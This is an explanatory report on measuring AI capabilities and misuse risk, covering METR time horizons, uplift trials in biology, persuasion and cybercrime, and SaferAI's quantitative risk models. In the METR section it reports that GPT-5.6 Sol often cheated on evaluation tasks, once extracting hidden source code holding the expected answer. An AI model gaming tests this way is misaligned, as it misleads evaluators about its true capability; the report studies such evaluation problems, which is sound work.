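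The recorded task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. The longest recorded lengths are probably too high, since a task often ranks among the longest partly because somebody overestimated its length. Correcting for this could lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, though METR is very unsure how large the effect is.

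METR's intervals account for chance in which tasks were included in its set, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty, but not for kinds of work that the set left out. In a follow-up, METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to operate a computer by sight. An assessor who needs to know about such tasks therefore has to test them.

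### How the analysis moves the result

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. The old procedure penalised steep curves, which made all of them slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length, so the correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

The shape of the curve can also produce odd results. METR took Opus 4.6's record and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours. The original curve had to be shallow to allow for occasional failures on very easy tasks, and this pushed its 50% point out to longer tasks.

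Cheating made a much larger difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
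|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because leaving out the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The interval in the first row puts the horizon almost certainly below 40 hours, but that result depends on METR's rule on cheating.

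METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models at software and research tasks. That seems reasonable, but it means the horizon itself contributed little to the judgement. A developer whose rule depends on one end of an interval would first have had to choose an interval.

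### What the horizon is still good for

Critics argue that the measure is too noisy to compare individual models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out more than a year later and was clearly more capable. *How to game the METR plot* adds that the older set had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, and that their topics were public. A developer could therefore raise its model's horizon by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to.

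METR accepts much of this and writes in its note that there is little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. However, models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so two models can be compared with somewhat more certainty than their separate intervals suggest.

The long-term trend is more reliable because horizons have grown from seconds to hours, so a twofold error matters less. At the pace METR measured for the period since 2023, such an error equals only about four months of progress.

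Equal multiples of task length may not be equal increases in difficulty, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Extrapolating from a period when models were progressing through the 2-to-30-minute range is therefore risky.

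There is also disagreement about what the trend means outside the test. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests with automatic scoring favour clear-cut tasks, while real work is messier. He cites internal OpenAI data in which the horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. These data are closer to real work, but they presumably depend on which tasks staff chose to hand over, so they aren't a random sample either. METR itself has found that models do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

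METR has since broadened its tests. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities on five tasks over ten business days. The tasks included a contest to speed up the training of a small language model and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. Repeating so few tasks can't show how the model would do on other research work.

The latest update of the horizon chart came in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to grow exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than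 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

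## Testing how much a model helps people do harm

METR's time horizon, like a benchmark score, measures what a model can do by itself. Someone who wants to misuse the model still has to ask it the right questions, notice when it is wrong and carry out the work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that many biology benchmarks use expert-written questions full of technical terms. An expert can also spot a mistake in the model's answer that a beginner would follow, so a high score may overstate how much the model helps a beginner. A low score can understate that help, because a person may be able to do a step the model failed.

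Uplift studies compare people who have a model's help with people who don't, and uplift is the difference between the two groups' results. If 30% of people succeed with the model and 20% succeed without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Uplift can be negative, because a model can mislead people or waste their time.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose dividing the two results instead of subtracting them:

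*U = result with the model / result without it*

The choice matters, as two invented tasks show:

| Task | Success without the model | Success with it | Difference | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1% | 5% | 4 points | 5 |
| Easier | 20% | 60% | 40 points | 3 |

If 1,000 people attempted each task, the model would add 40 successes on the hard task and 400 on the easier one. A risk assessment should use this difference because it measures added harm. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, partly because it allows comparisons between studies that measure different things, such as accuracy and quality. But these comparisons are valid only if the scales have a true zero. If a plan's score rises from 2 to 4 on a scale of 1 to 10, the ratio is 2. On a scale of 0 to 9, the same improvement would be from 1 to 3, and the ratio would be 3.

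If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model lets people do something they couldn't do before. In a small trial, the lack of successes may be due to chance. When none of 20 people succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. Evaluators should therefore publish both groups' results and sizes so that readers can calculate whichever figure they need.

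### How to set up a trial

Evaluators start by deciding which attackers the participants represent. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) describes attackers by their technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time, and wants evaluators to record these before the trial. For cybercrime, evaluators might choose people who can program a little, have never broken into a system, and have two weeks to work alone.

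Results for one kind of attacker don't carry over to others. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, lone actors mainly gain information and help with problems, but still lack the skill to carry out the work. Organised groups can pool their skills and use the same information more effectively. State programmes may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, but a modest improvement could matter more in their hands. The review therefore recommends a separate uplift figure for each kind of user.

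The participants need a harmless task that demands the same abilities as the harmful one. In the cybercrime trial, they could try to copy a dummy file from a network built for the purpose. The comparison group gets the tools people ordinarily have, such as a search engine and standard security software. If the trial is meant to measure what releasing another model would add, that group should also have the models that are already public.

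A computer then assigns people to the groups at random, so that only chance can make one group more skilled than the other. Before anyone starts, the evaluators register the main outcome, the number of participants and the planned analysis. Here the main outcome might be the share of people who obtain the file within two weeks. The people who judge the results shouldn't know who had the model, although the participants will.

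Vaccaro and colleagues suggest adding a condition in which the model works alone. If the model does as well alone as people do with its help, those people may simply be passing on its output, and a cheaper automated test would have produced much the same result.

### A trial with 153 beginners

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind in biology. From June to August 2025, 153 people attempted five laboratory tasks modelled on the steps of producing a virus, using safe materials. Participants had at most two weeks' experience of such work, and they had 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices and network.

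The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing three core tasks. In the group with models, 4 people (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the group without. The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

The interval is this wide because only nine people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues estimate that, at the rates they actually saw, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. It would probably have missed such a near-doubling, so it isn't proof that models don't help.

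The results don't prove that models help, either. In an analysis designed after the results were in, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and its upper end matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence. By this analysis, there is about a 1 in 7 chance that models have no effect on success or reduce it. The group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but these results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the early ones.

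The results for growing cells, one of the core tasks, show why researchers should fix the analysis in advance. Among all participants, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. If models made no difference, a lead at least this large would occur about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit. Among the 128 who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, and a lead at least that large would occur by chance 2.5% of the time. Researchers who chose the analysis afterwards could have reported either result. Hong and colleagues had already named the full group as their main analysis, which is safer because having a model may affect who stays in the study.

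### How much uplift a trial can rule out

Vaccaro and colleagues want evaluators to plan for the smallest effect that would worry them, such as a ratio of 5. If the result isn't significant, they should then show that the true effect lies within limits set beforehand. By that standard, the laboratory trial is fairly reassuring. The upper end of its interval for the core tasks is 2.62, so a fivefold increase is very unlikely for these people, tasks and models.

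A government that would find a doubling unacceptable needs a much larger trial. To have a 95% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, evaluators would need about 530 people in each group at the usual 5% significance level. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a level of 0.5% for novel claims, which would raise the number to about 800. Vaccaro and colleagues accept 5% because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. The 5% level seems better for safety trials, because the budget usually limits the number of participants and evaluators would miss more real effects at a stricter level.

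*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that statistical significance tests don't make sense for uplift studies, which should instead describe how AI changes the way people work. Hong and colleagues' records show the value of such description. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that beginners needed to see the work done. People with models also lost confidence in them between the second week and the eighth, while people without them grew surer that models would have helped. But a developer deciding on a release needs at least a rough range for how many more people would succeed, which these observations can't provide.

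### Persuasion is easier to measure

A trial gives a much clearer answer when every participant provides a usable result. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had AI models compete with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first published in June 2026. The researchers, from the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, ran four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

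In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. The system then randomly assigned them to a human persuader, an AI persuader or, as a control, a chat with an AI about a neutral topic. Participants did not know whether their partner was human. After a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, they rated the policy again. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000, and the debaters among them had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours on research.

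| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved beyond the control, in points | AI's lead over them (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The intervals are narrow enough to show that the AI was more persuasive than the debaters. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had practised against it fell to zero, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Its advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how much information it can deliver, although accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally well.

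In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers from a fundraising firm raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Giving away money after being persuaded is close to the behaviour a fraudster wants, but most fraud victims lose more than £1.

Most of the effect on attitudes faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. They found no lasting effect on donations. The decay matters more for a political campaign that starts months before a vote than for a fraudster who needs the victim to pay immediately.

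The study shows what someone gains by replacing human persuaders with AI, the relevant comparison for a criminal who wants to automate thousands of conversations. It doesn't measure uplift in the strict sense, because no group of human persuaders had an AI to help them. A criminal who writes his own messages with an AI's advice might gain more or less.

The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both from 2026, so the results are also more current than those of the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their figures as a worst case, because both models and people's skill in using them will improve.

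### The case for a standard measure

Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift to become a core safety metric, reported as routinely as benchmark scores. They argue that red teams usually stop once a model produces harmful text, without asking whether anyone could use it or could have found it with a search engine. Developers have also committed to monitoring uplift. OpenAI, for example, says it will track whether its models give beginners "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with biological threats, meaning help they would not otherwise have.

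The evidence is thin. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of harmful tasks. Four don't give the number of participants, and only one has public data. Five report ratios, which range from 0.94 to 2.5. The only one on cybersecurity involved 62 volunteers at Meta and found no significant effect.

The highest ratio came from a test in which people wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons with help from Claude Opus 4. Participants in the laboratory trial could use the same model, but their estimated gain per task was much smaller. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing such figures directly, because written plans and physical results are different outcomes. Even so, a developer that ran only the written test could not tell how much of the gain carries over to laboratory work.

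To keep up with new releases, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores. They would fit a formula to past trials and run new trials as spot checks or when predicted uplift exceeds a set limit. The formula is likely to fail on new models, as team A's test did. There are only a handful of past trials to fit it to, so routine trials would have to come before the formula.

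### Problems in practice

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them in mid-2025. The studies had a median of 110 participants, and three of the 16 studies will probably remain unpublished for commercial or security reasons.

Models can change during a trial. Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 about two thirds of the way through theirs and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. Everyone in the group with models got the new ones at the same time, so the comparison remained fair, but the result covers a changing set of models. Unannounced updates are harder to handle. A researcher planning a cybersecurity trial told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests although its name hadn't changed. Developers can solve this by keeping a fixed version available for the whole trial.

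People also get better at using AI with practice. One interviewee from an AI company expected complete novices to show little uplift at first but perhaps to succeed after six months of practice. In the laboratory trial, everyone had four hours of training, yet 40% of those given models never uploaded an image for analysis. Evaluators can train participants for longer, measure their experience, and balance it between the groups. They should also say whether a result applies to people's present skill or to the skill they may have a few years after the model's release. This distinction matters most for a model that anyone can download and keep.

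Keeping AI away from the comparison group is increasingly difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants may use chatbots after hours. Some evaluators lend participants locked laptops, or let them admit to breaking the rules without penalty so that the evaluators can exclude the affected data. But people may also avoid a trial that takes AI away. In a study of programmers' productivity, METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of developers withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the study probably underestimated its effect.

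Evaluators could instead let the comparison group use older models, but this can hide a large cumulative increase. If each new model raises the success rate by 20% over the one before, no single release looks alarming, yet after five releases the rate is about 2.5 times the original. Using two comparison groups, one with existing models and one without AI, would show both the latest increase and the total.

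Real attackers don't volunteer for trials, and the students or professionals who stand in for them have different motives. Trials can also miss rare cases. If a model supplied the one missing skill for 1 person in 200, a group of 77 would have a 68% chance of containing no such person, but a model with millions of users would reach thousands of them. Evaluators can look for people who already have most of the necessary skills and test them separately, but this makes the sample smaller and less typical.

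Results on a harmless stand-in task may also fail to predict results on the harmful one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose rating tasks on features such as the expertise, tools and time they require, then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. In the main text, they say a stand-in task should explain at least 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks, but in the appendix they recommend a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%. Researchers also cannot ethically check the prediction on the harmful task itself.

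Realistic tests are easier to run in cybersecurity, because participants can legally attack a copy of a company network, which can include the same software, staff accounts and active defenders as the real one. Researchers still have to choose which routes to harm to test, and one interviewee warned Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on others.

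## Turning test results into an estimate of risk

An uplift trial can show how many more people complete a task with a model's help. To work out the resulting harm, an assessor also has to estimate how many people would try, how often, and how much each success would harm the victims. A risk model combines these estimates.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has published a six-step procedure for building risk models from benchmark scores (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*). Assessors choose scenarios, split each one into factors, estimate the baseline risk, pick key risk indicators (usually benchmark scores), estimate the uplift at each level of those indicators, and combine the estimates by repeated random sampling. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues,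 2025) applies the procedure to cybercrime.

### Scenarios and factors

SaferAI defines a scenario by who attacks, whom they attack and how. Its lists of attackers, targets and methods allow 560 combinations, which the researchers reduced to nine, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They favoured attacks that were common in past records and dropped unrealistic ones, such as amateurs sabotaging a power station. They also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. This saves effort, but the nine scenarios therefore can't show how often AI matters across cybercrime as a whole.

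Each scenario has four factors:

*expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × harm per success*

The probability of success is itself a product, because an attacker has to get through several steps in turn:

*P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁)*

Here *P(s₂ | s₁)* is the probability that someone who has completed step 1 also completes step 2. SaferAI takes the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, and includes a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack.

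Suppose criminal gangs extort money from companies by locking their data (all the figures in this example are invented):

| Step | Chance without AI | Chance with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the company's network | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Reach the important systems, having got in | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Carry out the extortion, having reached them | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Whole attack | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Gangs that get into a network tend to be more skilled, so they are more likely than other gangs to complete the next step. An expert who estimated every step for gangs in general would underestimate the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

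Some steps can be done in more than one way. If a gang tries two independent routes into a network, one with a 30% chance of success and the other with a 20% chance, its probability of getting in is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%.

Splitting an attack into more steps makes each one easier to estimate and shows where AI helps most. But experts who estimate a very narrow step may each picture a different attack, so the product of their answers may describe an attack that nobody would carry out. More steps also take more of the experts' time.

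### The baseline

If 100 gangs each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000, the expected harm without AI is:

*100 × 10 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $10 million a year*

SaferAI took its baseline figures from government agencies, police, security companies and the press. Most of the figures date from before criminals widely used AI. An expert then reviewed each risk model. To test whether this review would catch mistakes, the researchers gave one reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, but they tested only one person.

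Incomplete records of past attacks are a bigger weakness. Calculating a success rate requires a count of failed attacks, which attackers don't publish, and victims often keep attacks quiet to protect their reputation. Even less data exists for biology. Anterola and colleagues point out that there is no database of biological attacks, so experts have to reason about events that have never happened. For the risk that a model acts against its developers, there is no baseline without AI to compare with.

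Criminals already have other models, so even a good baseline of this kind doesn't show how much harm one more release would add. Suppose those models have raised the yearly harm in the example to $24 million, and a new model would raise it to $27.5 million. That total is $17.5 million higher than in a world without AI, but the new model adds only $3.5 million of the increase. An assessor would therefore have to run the risk model twice, once with the best AI criminals can already get and once with the new one.

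The baseline without AI will also become harder to update. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, notes that databases of software flaws don't usually record whether an attack involved AI. As more criminals use AI undetected, fewer recent attacks can serve as examples of what people do without it.

### From a benchmark score to uplift

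SaferAI looked at two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks when choosing its key risk indicators. It wanted realistic tests that other researchers trusted and on which the best models still scored well below the maximum. It rejected most of them, often because they used multiple-choice questions or an AI grader, and kept two. Cybench consists of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench of 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people for reporting them. Neither measures how well a model deceives people, which matters a lot in phishing.

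Red-teaming and uplift trials could also serve as indicators. Murray and colleagues consider them more comprehensive than benchmarks, but they are expensive, and each result applies only to the model tested. Incident records may become more useful. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of Anthropic analysed 832 accounts in a study of attackers who use AI, and mapped the activity onto the same MITRE catalogue. Such data can show which steps of an attack criminals actually use AI for, at least among those the company caught.

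Nobody has measured how a benchmark score translates into successful crimes, so SaferAI has experts estimate it. They imagine that criminals have full access to an AI that reliably solves a particular benchmark task and all easier ones but usually fails at harder ones. They then estimate each factor for criminals with that AI, and do the same for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. In the example, their answers might combine to give:

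| Hardest of five tasks the AI can solve | Chance that an attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Task 1 | 5% |
| Task 2 | 6% |
| Task 3 | 8% |
| Task 4 | 11% |
| Task 5 | 15% |

Once the experts have filled in such tables, anyone who knows a new model's benchmark score can look up an estimate for that model. SaferAI has to assume that models solve the tasks in order of difficulty, which they don't always do.

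SaferAI collects the estimates using a version of the Delphi method in which experts estimate separately, discuss their reasons in a workshop and then estimate again on their own. For each factor and task, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lies in that range. For a scenario with ten factors and five tasks, each expert makes 50 of these four-number estimates in each of the two rounds. SaferAI skips any factor that already has a probability of 85% or more without AI, since AI can't raise it much further.

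### Combining the estimates

Suppose the new model can solve task 3, and the experts think that it would also attract more gangs, let each gang make more attempts and raise the damage slightly:

*130 × 12 × 0.08 × $220,000 = about $27.5 million a year*

The harm is 2.746 times the baseline. How much of the increase is attributed to the probability of success depends on the order in which the factors are changed. Changing it first adds $6 million, or 34% of the increase, while changing it after the other three adds $10.3 million, or 59%. SaferAI avoids this dependence by comparing the factors' logarithms, which sum to the logarithm of their product. The share for the probability of success is then ln 1.6 / ln 2.746 = 0.470 / 1.010, or about 47%.

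| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Share of the increase (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 100 | 130 | 1.3 | 26% |
| Attempts per gang | 10 | 12 | 1.2 | 18% |
| Probability of success | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1.6 | 47% |
| Harm per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 | 9% |

Defenders could use such a table to decide where to spend money. All of the improvement in the attack's success came from the steps of getting into the network and moving through it, so better backups would not cancel that gain, although they might still reduce the harm.

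Each figure in the formula is a mean, and the mean can be far from an expert's best guess. For quantities such as the harm per success, SaferAI uses a PERT distribution, which runs from a minimum *a* to a maximum *b* and peaks at the most likely value *m*. Its mean is:

*mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6*

Suppose an expert thinks that an attack most likely costs $110,000 but could cost as little as $60,000 or as much as $820,000. The mean is ($60,000 + 4 × $110,000 + $820,000) / 6 = $220,000, twice the most likely value, because the maximum is much further from the most likely value than the minimum is. Experts are rarely certain that the true value lies within their range, so SaferAI chooses *a* and *b* to match their stated confidence.

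The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies these values. Repeating this many times produces a range of estimates for the expected harm.

Taking all the factors from the same expert matters. Suppose one expert expects 100 attackers with a 4% chance of success and another expects 300 with a 12% chance. If each attacker makes one attempt, the experts expect 4 and 36 successes, an average of 20. If the computer picked an expert separately for each factor, the average would drop to 16, and half the draws would pair one expert's number of attackers with the other's chance of success, a combination neither expert believes in.

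The simulation's range shows how unsure the experts are about the average yearly harm, so the harm in a bad year could be far above the range's upper end. Murray and colleagues therefore recommend modelling extreme events separately. The simulation also leaves out some links between factors. If attacks succeed more often, for example, more criminals will probably want to try them, but SaferAI's risk models don't connect the two. Jackson and colleagues explain that modellers tend to leave such links out because the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 10 with five factors to 45 with ten.

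### What the cyber study found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. It was higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every benchmark task. No single factor explained the increases across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor.

These results rest on very few human judgements. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Larger panels are possible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to estimate how severe various AI harms would be over five years. But those questions are broad, and probably only a few of the 272 could judge how a hacking exercise bears on one stage of a ransomware attack.

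The nine experts agreed more closely on probabilities, which can't exceed 1, than on quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of criminals AI might attract. Some answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it, and another gave the same estimate for an easy benchmark task as for the hardest one.

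For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists and having it answer as each of them. On the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Such gaps grow when the factors are multiplied. If the simulated experts' estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the harm per success were each half the human ones, their total would be an eighth of the human total. In the study, the two groups' estimates of the total increase sometimes differed by a factor of ten or more.

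In two scenarios, espionage by top-level state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated harm fell when attackers had AI. This is hard to believe, since skilled attackers could stop using AI if it didn't help them. Murray and colleagues give two explanations. The simulated experts lowered several factors slightly on the grounds that current AI might mislead attackers or slow them down, and these small reductions multiplied into a large one. Their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline.

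Under the PERT formula, the narrower ranges could reduce the estimate. Suppose the baseline harm per attack is most likely $100,000, with a range from $60,000 to $740,000, which gives a mean of $200,000. A simulated expert raises the most likely value to $110,000 but gives a range from $60,000 to $160,000. The mean harm per attack then falls by 45%, to $110,000, even though the most likely value has risen.

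The study's largest increase, for phishing by amateurs, is also doubtful. The simulated experts reasonably cited AI's ability to research victims and write personalised emails, but neither benchmark tests this ability, so the estimate has little basis in the scores that were supposed to support it.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think comparisons, such as which kinds of attack deserve attention first, could still be useful. Even those need care, because changing the shape of a range can move a scenario up or down the ranking even when the experts' beliefs about attacks stay the same.

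The true harm could also be lower than the study estimated, because it didn't model how defenders would respond and it assumed that criminals get everything the AI can offer. SaferAI suggests adding a factor for the chance that criminals get past the safeguards. If 40% of the gangs in the example got past them and the rest carried on as before, the AI would add about $7 million a year in harm instead of $17.5 million. The factor has to apply only to the added harm, since a model's safeguards don't prevent crimes committed without it.

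### Can AI systems replace the experts?

A three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), which tested simulated panels as a faster alternative. The panels saw AI agents' scores on a cybersecurity benchmark, with one score withheld, and estimated the missing score. On three benchmarks, panels run with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12.3 to 20 points.

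These results support the panels' best guesses more than their stated uncertainty. The true score fell within their plausible ranges only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The panels' accuracy also depended on recognising the agents. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of both the agents and the benchmark, the panels' estimates for Cybench no longer rose with the true scores. This matters because a risk model often needs estimates for an AI that doesn't exist yet, which a simulated expert can't recognise.

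Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's ransomware study. Their simulated panels agreed with the nine experts on most quantities but differed consistently on one. Lorenz and Fritz read the panels' reasoning and found that the question was ambiguous. After they reworded it and ran it again, the estimates became consistent. For now, the most practical use of simulated experts may be to help research teams find and fix confusing questions before taking up weeks of a human expert's time.

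Agreement between people and machines is weaker evidence than it looks, because both may have learned from the same reports on cybercrime. No one has yet tested whether either group's estimates predict how much damage criminals do.

### When an indicator expires

The highest Cybench score used in SaferAI's study was 55%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. *CT0* (2026), a paper that introduces a competing AI system, reports that the best systems went from solving under 20% of Cybench challenges to over 80% in two years. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 27 of 33, and a system from the paper's own developers solved 28. These systems had three attempts at each challenge, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 55%, but *CT0* concludes that this version of the test no longer separates the strongest models.

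SaferAI's own criteria rule out a benchmark in this state, and the table of invented estimates shows why. Any AI that can solve task 5 gets a 15% chance of success, so a later model that is twice as good at hacking also gets 15%. The estimated risk stops rising because the benchmark has no harder tasks, and someone who saw only the estimates might think the danger had levelled off.

"Evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months," according to Stanford University's AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both reached the limits of the AI Security Institute's test suite, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

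Evaluators can get more use out of an old benchmark by scoring it differently. Cybench's developers also defined a version that divides the 40 challenges into 171 guided subtasks, and *CT0* uses it with a single attempt at each subtask. The strongest comparison model scored 56.1% on this version. This scoring makes differences between models visible again, but the experts' estimates don't apply to these scores, because they were for an AI that solves whole challenges without guidance. An AI that completes 56% of the guided subtasks might be much less useful to a criminal than one that solves 55% of the challenges on its own.

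Switching to a harder benchmark also means collecting new estimates. If that takes four months and AI models saturate the benchmark within a year, the risk model is usable for only eight months of that year. SaferAI could shorten the gap by choosing the next benchmark before the current one is saturated and asking the experts for estimates on both at once. Some AI models would then have scores on both benchmarks, so SaferAI could check whether the two sets of estimates agree.

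### Is a rough number better than none?

Critics of this kind of risk model can object that it makes guesses look more precise than they are. A figure such as $27.5 million looks like the result of an audit, although every input was somebody's judgement. Multiplying the inputs also compounds their errors. If an expert overestimates each of five factors by 50%, the product is 7.6 times the true value. If the errors were unrelated, some would cancel out, and the product would typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.5. But a person who overrates AI in general will probably overrate it at every step.

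Alternatively, experts could estimate the total risk directly. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post about SaferAI's project, suspected that cybersecurity experts would do better if someone described a new model's abilities to them and asked for the yearly risk. This would avoid multiplying errors across steps, and experts might take into account routes to harm that a list of steps leaves out. But nobody could check how they had reached the number or know which part to revise when a new test result came in. A team could try both methods on the same scenario with little extra work, and a large difference between the answers would suggest a problem with at least one of them.

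SaferAI's main defence of numerical estimates is that they show disagreements between experts that a word like "significant" would hide. Suppose two experts both call the risk from a new model "significant" and put it at $27.5 million a year. One expects 130 gangs with an 8% chance of success, because they think AI makes attacks more effective. The other expects 208 gangs with a 5% chance, because they think AI attracts more attackers. An uplift trial could test the first view. Testing the second would require evidence about what draws people into cybercrime, and if that view is right, the best safeguard might be stricter checks on who gets access to the model.

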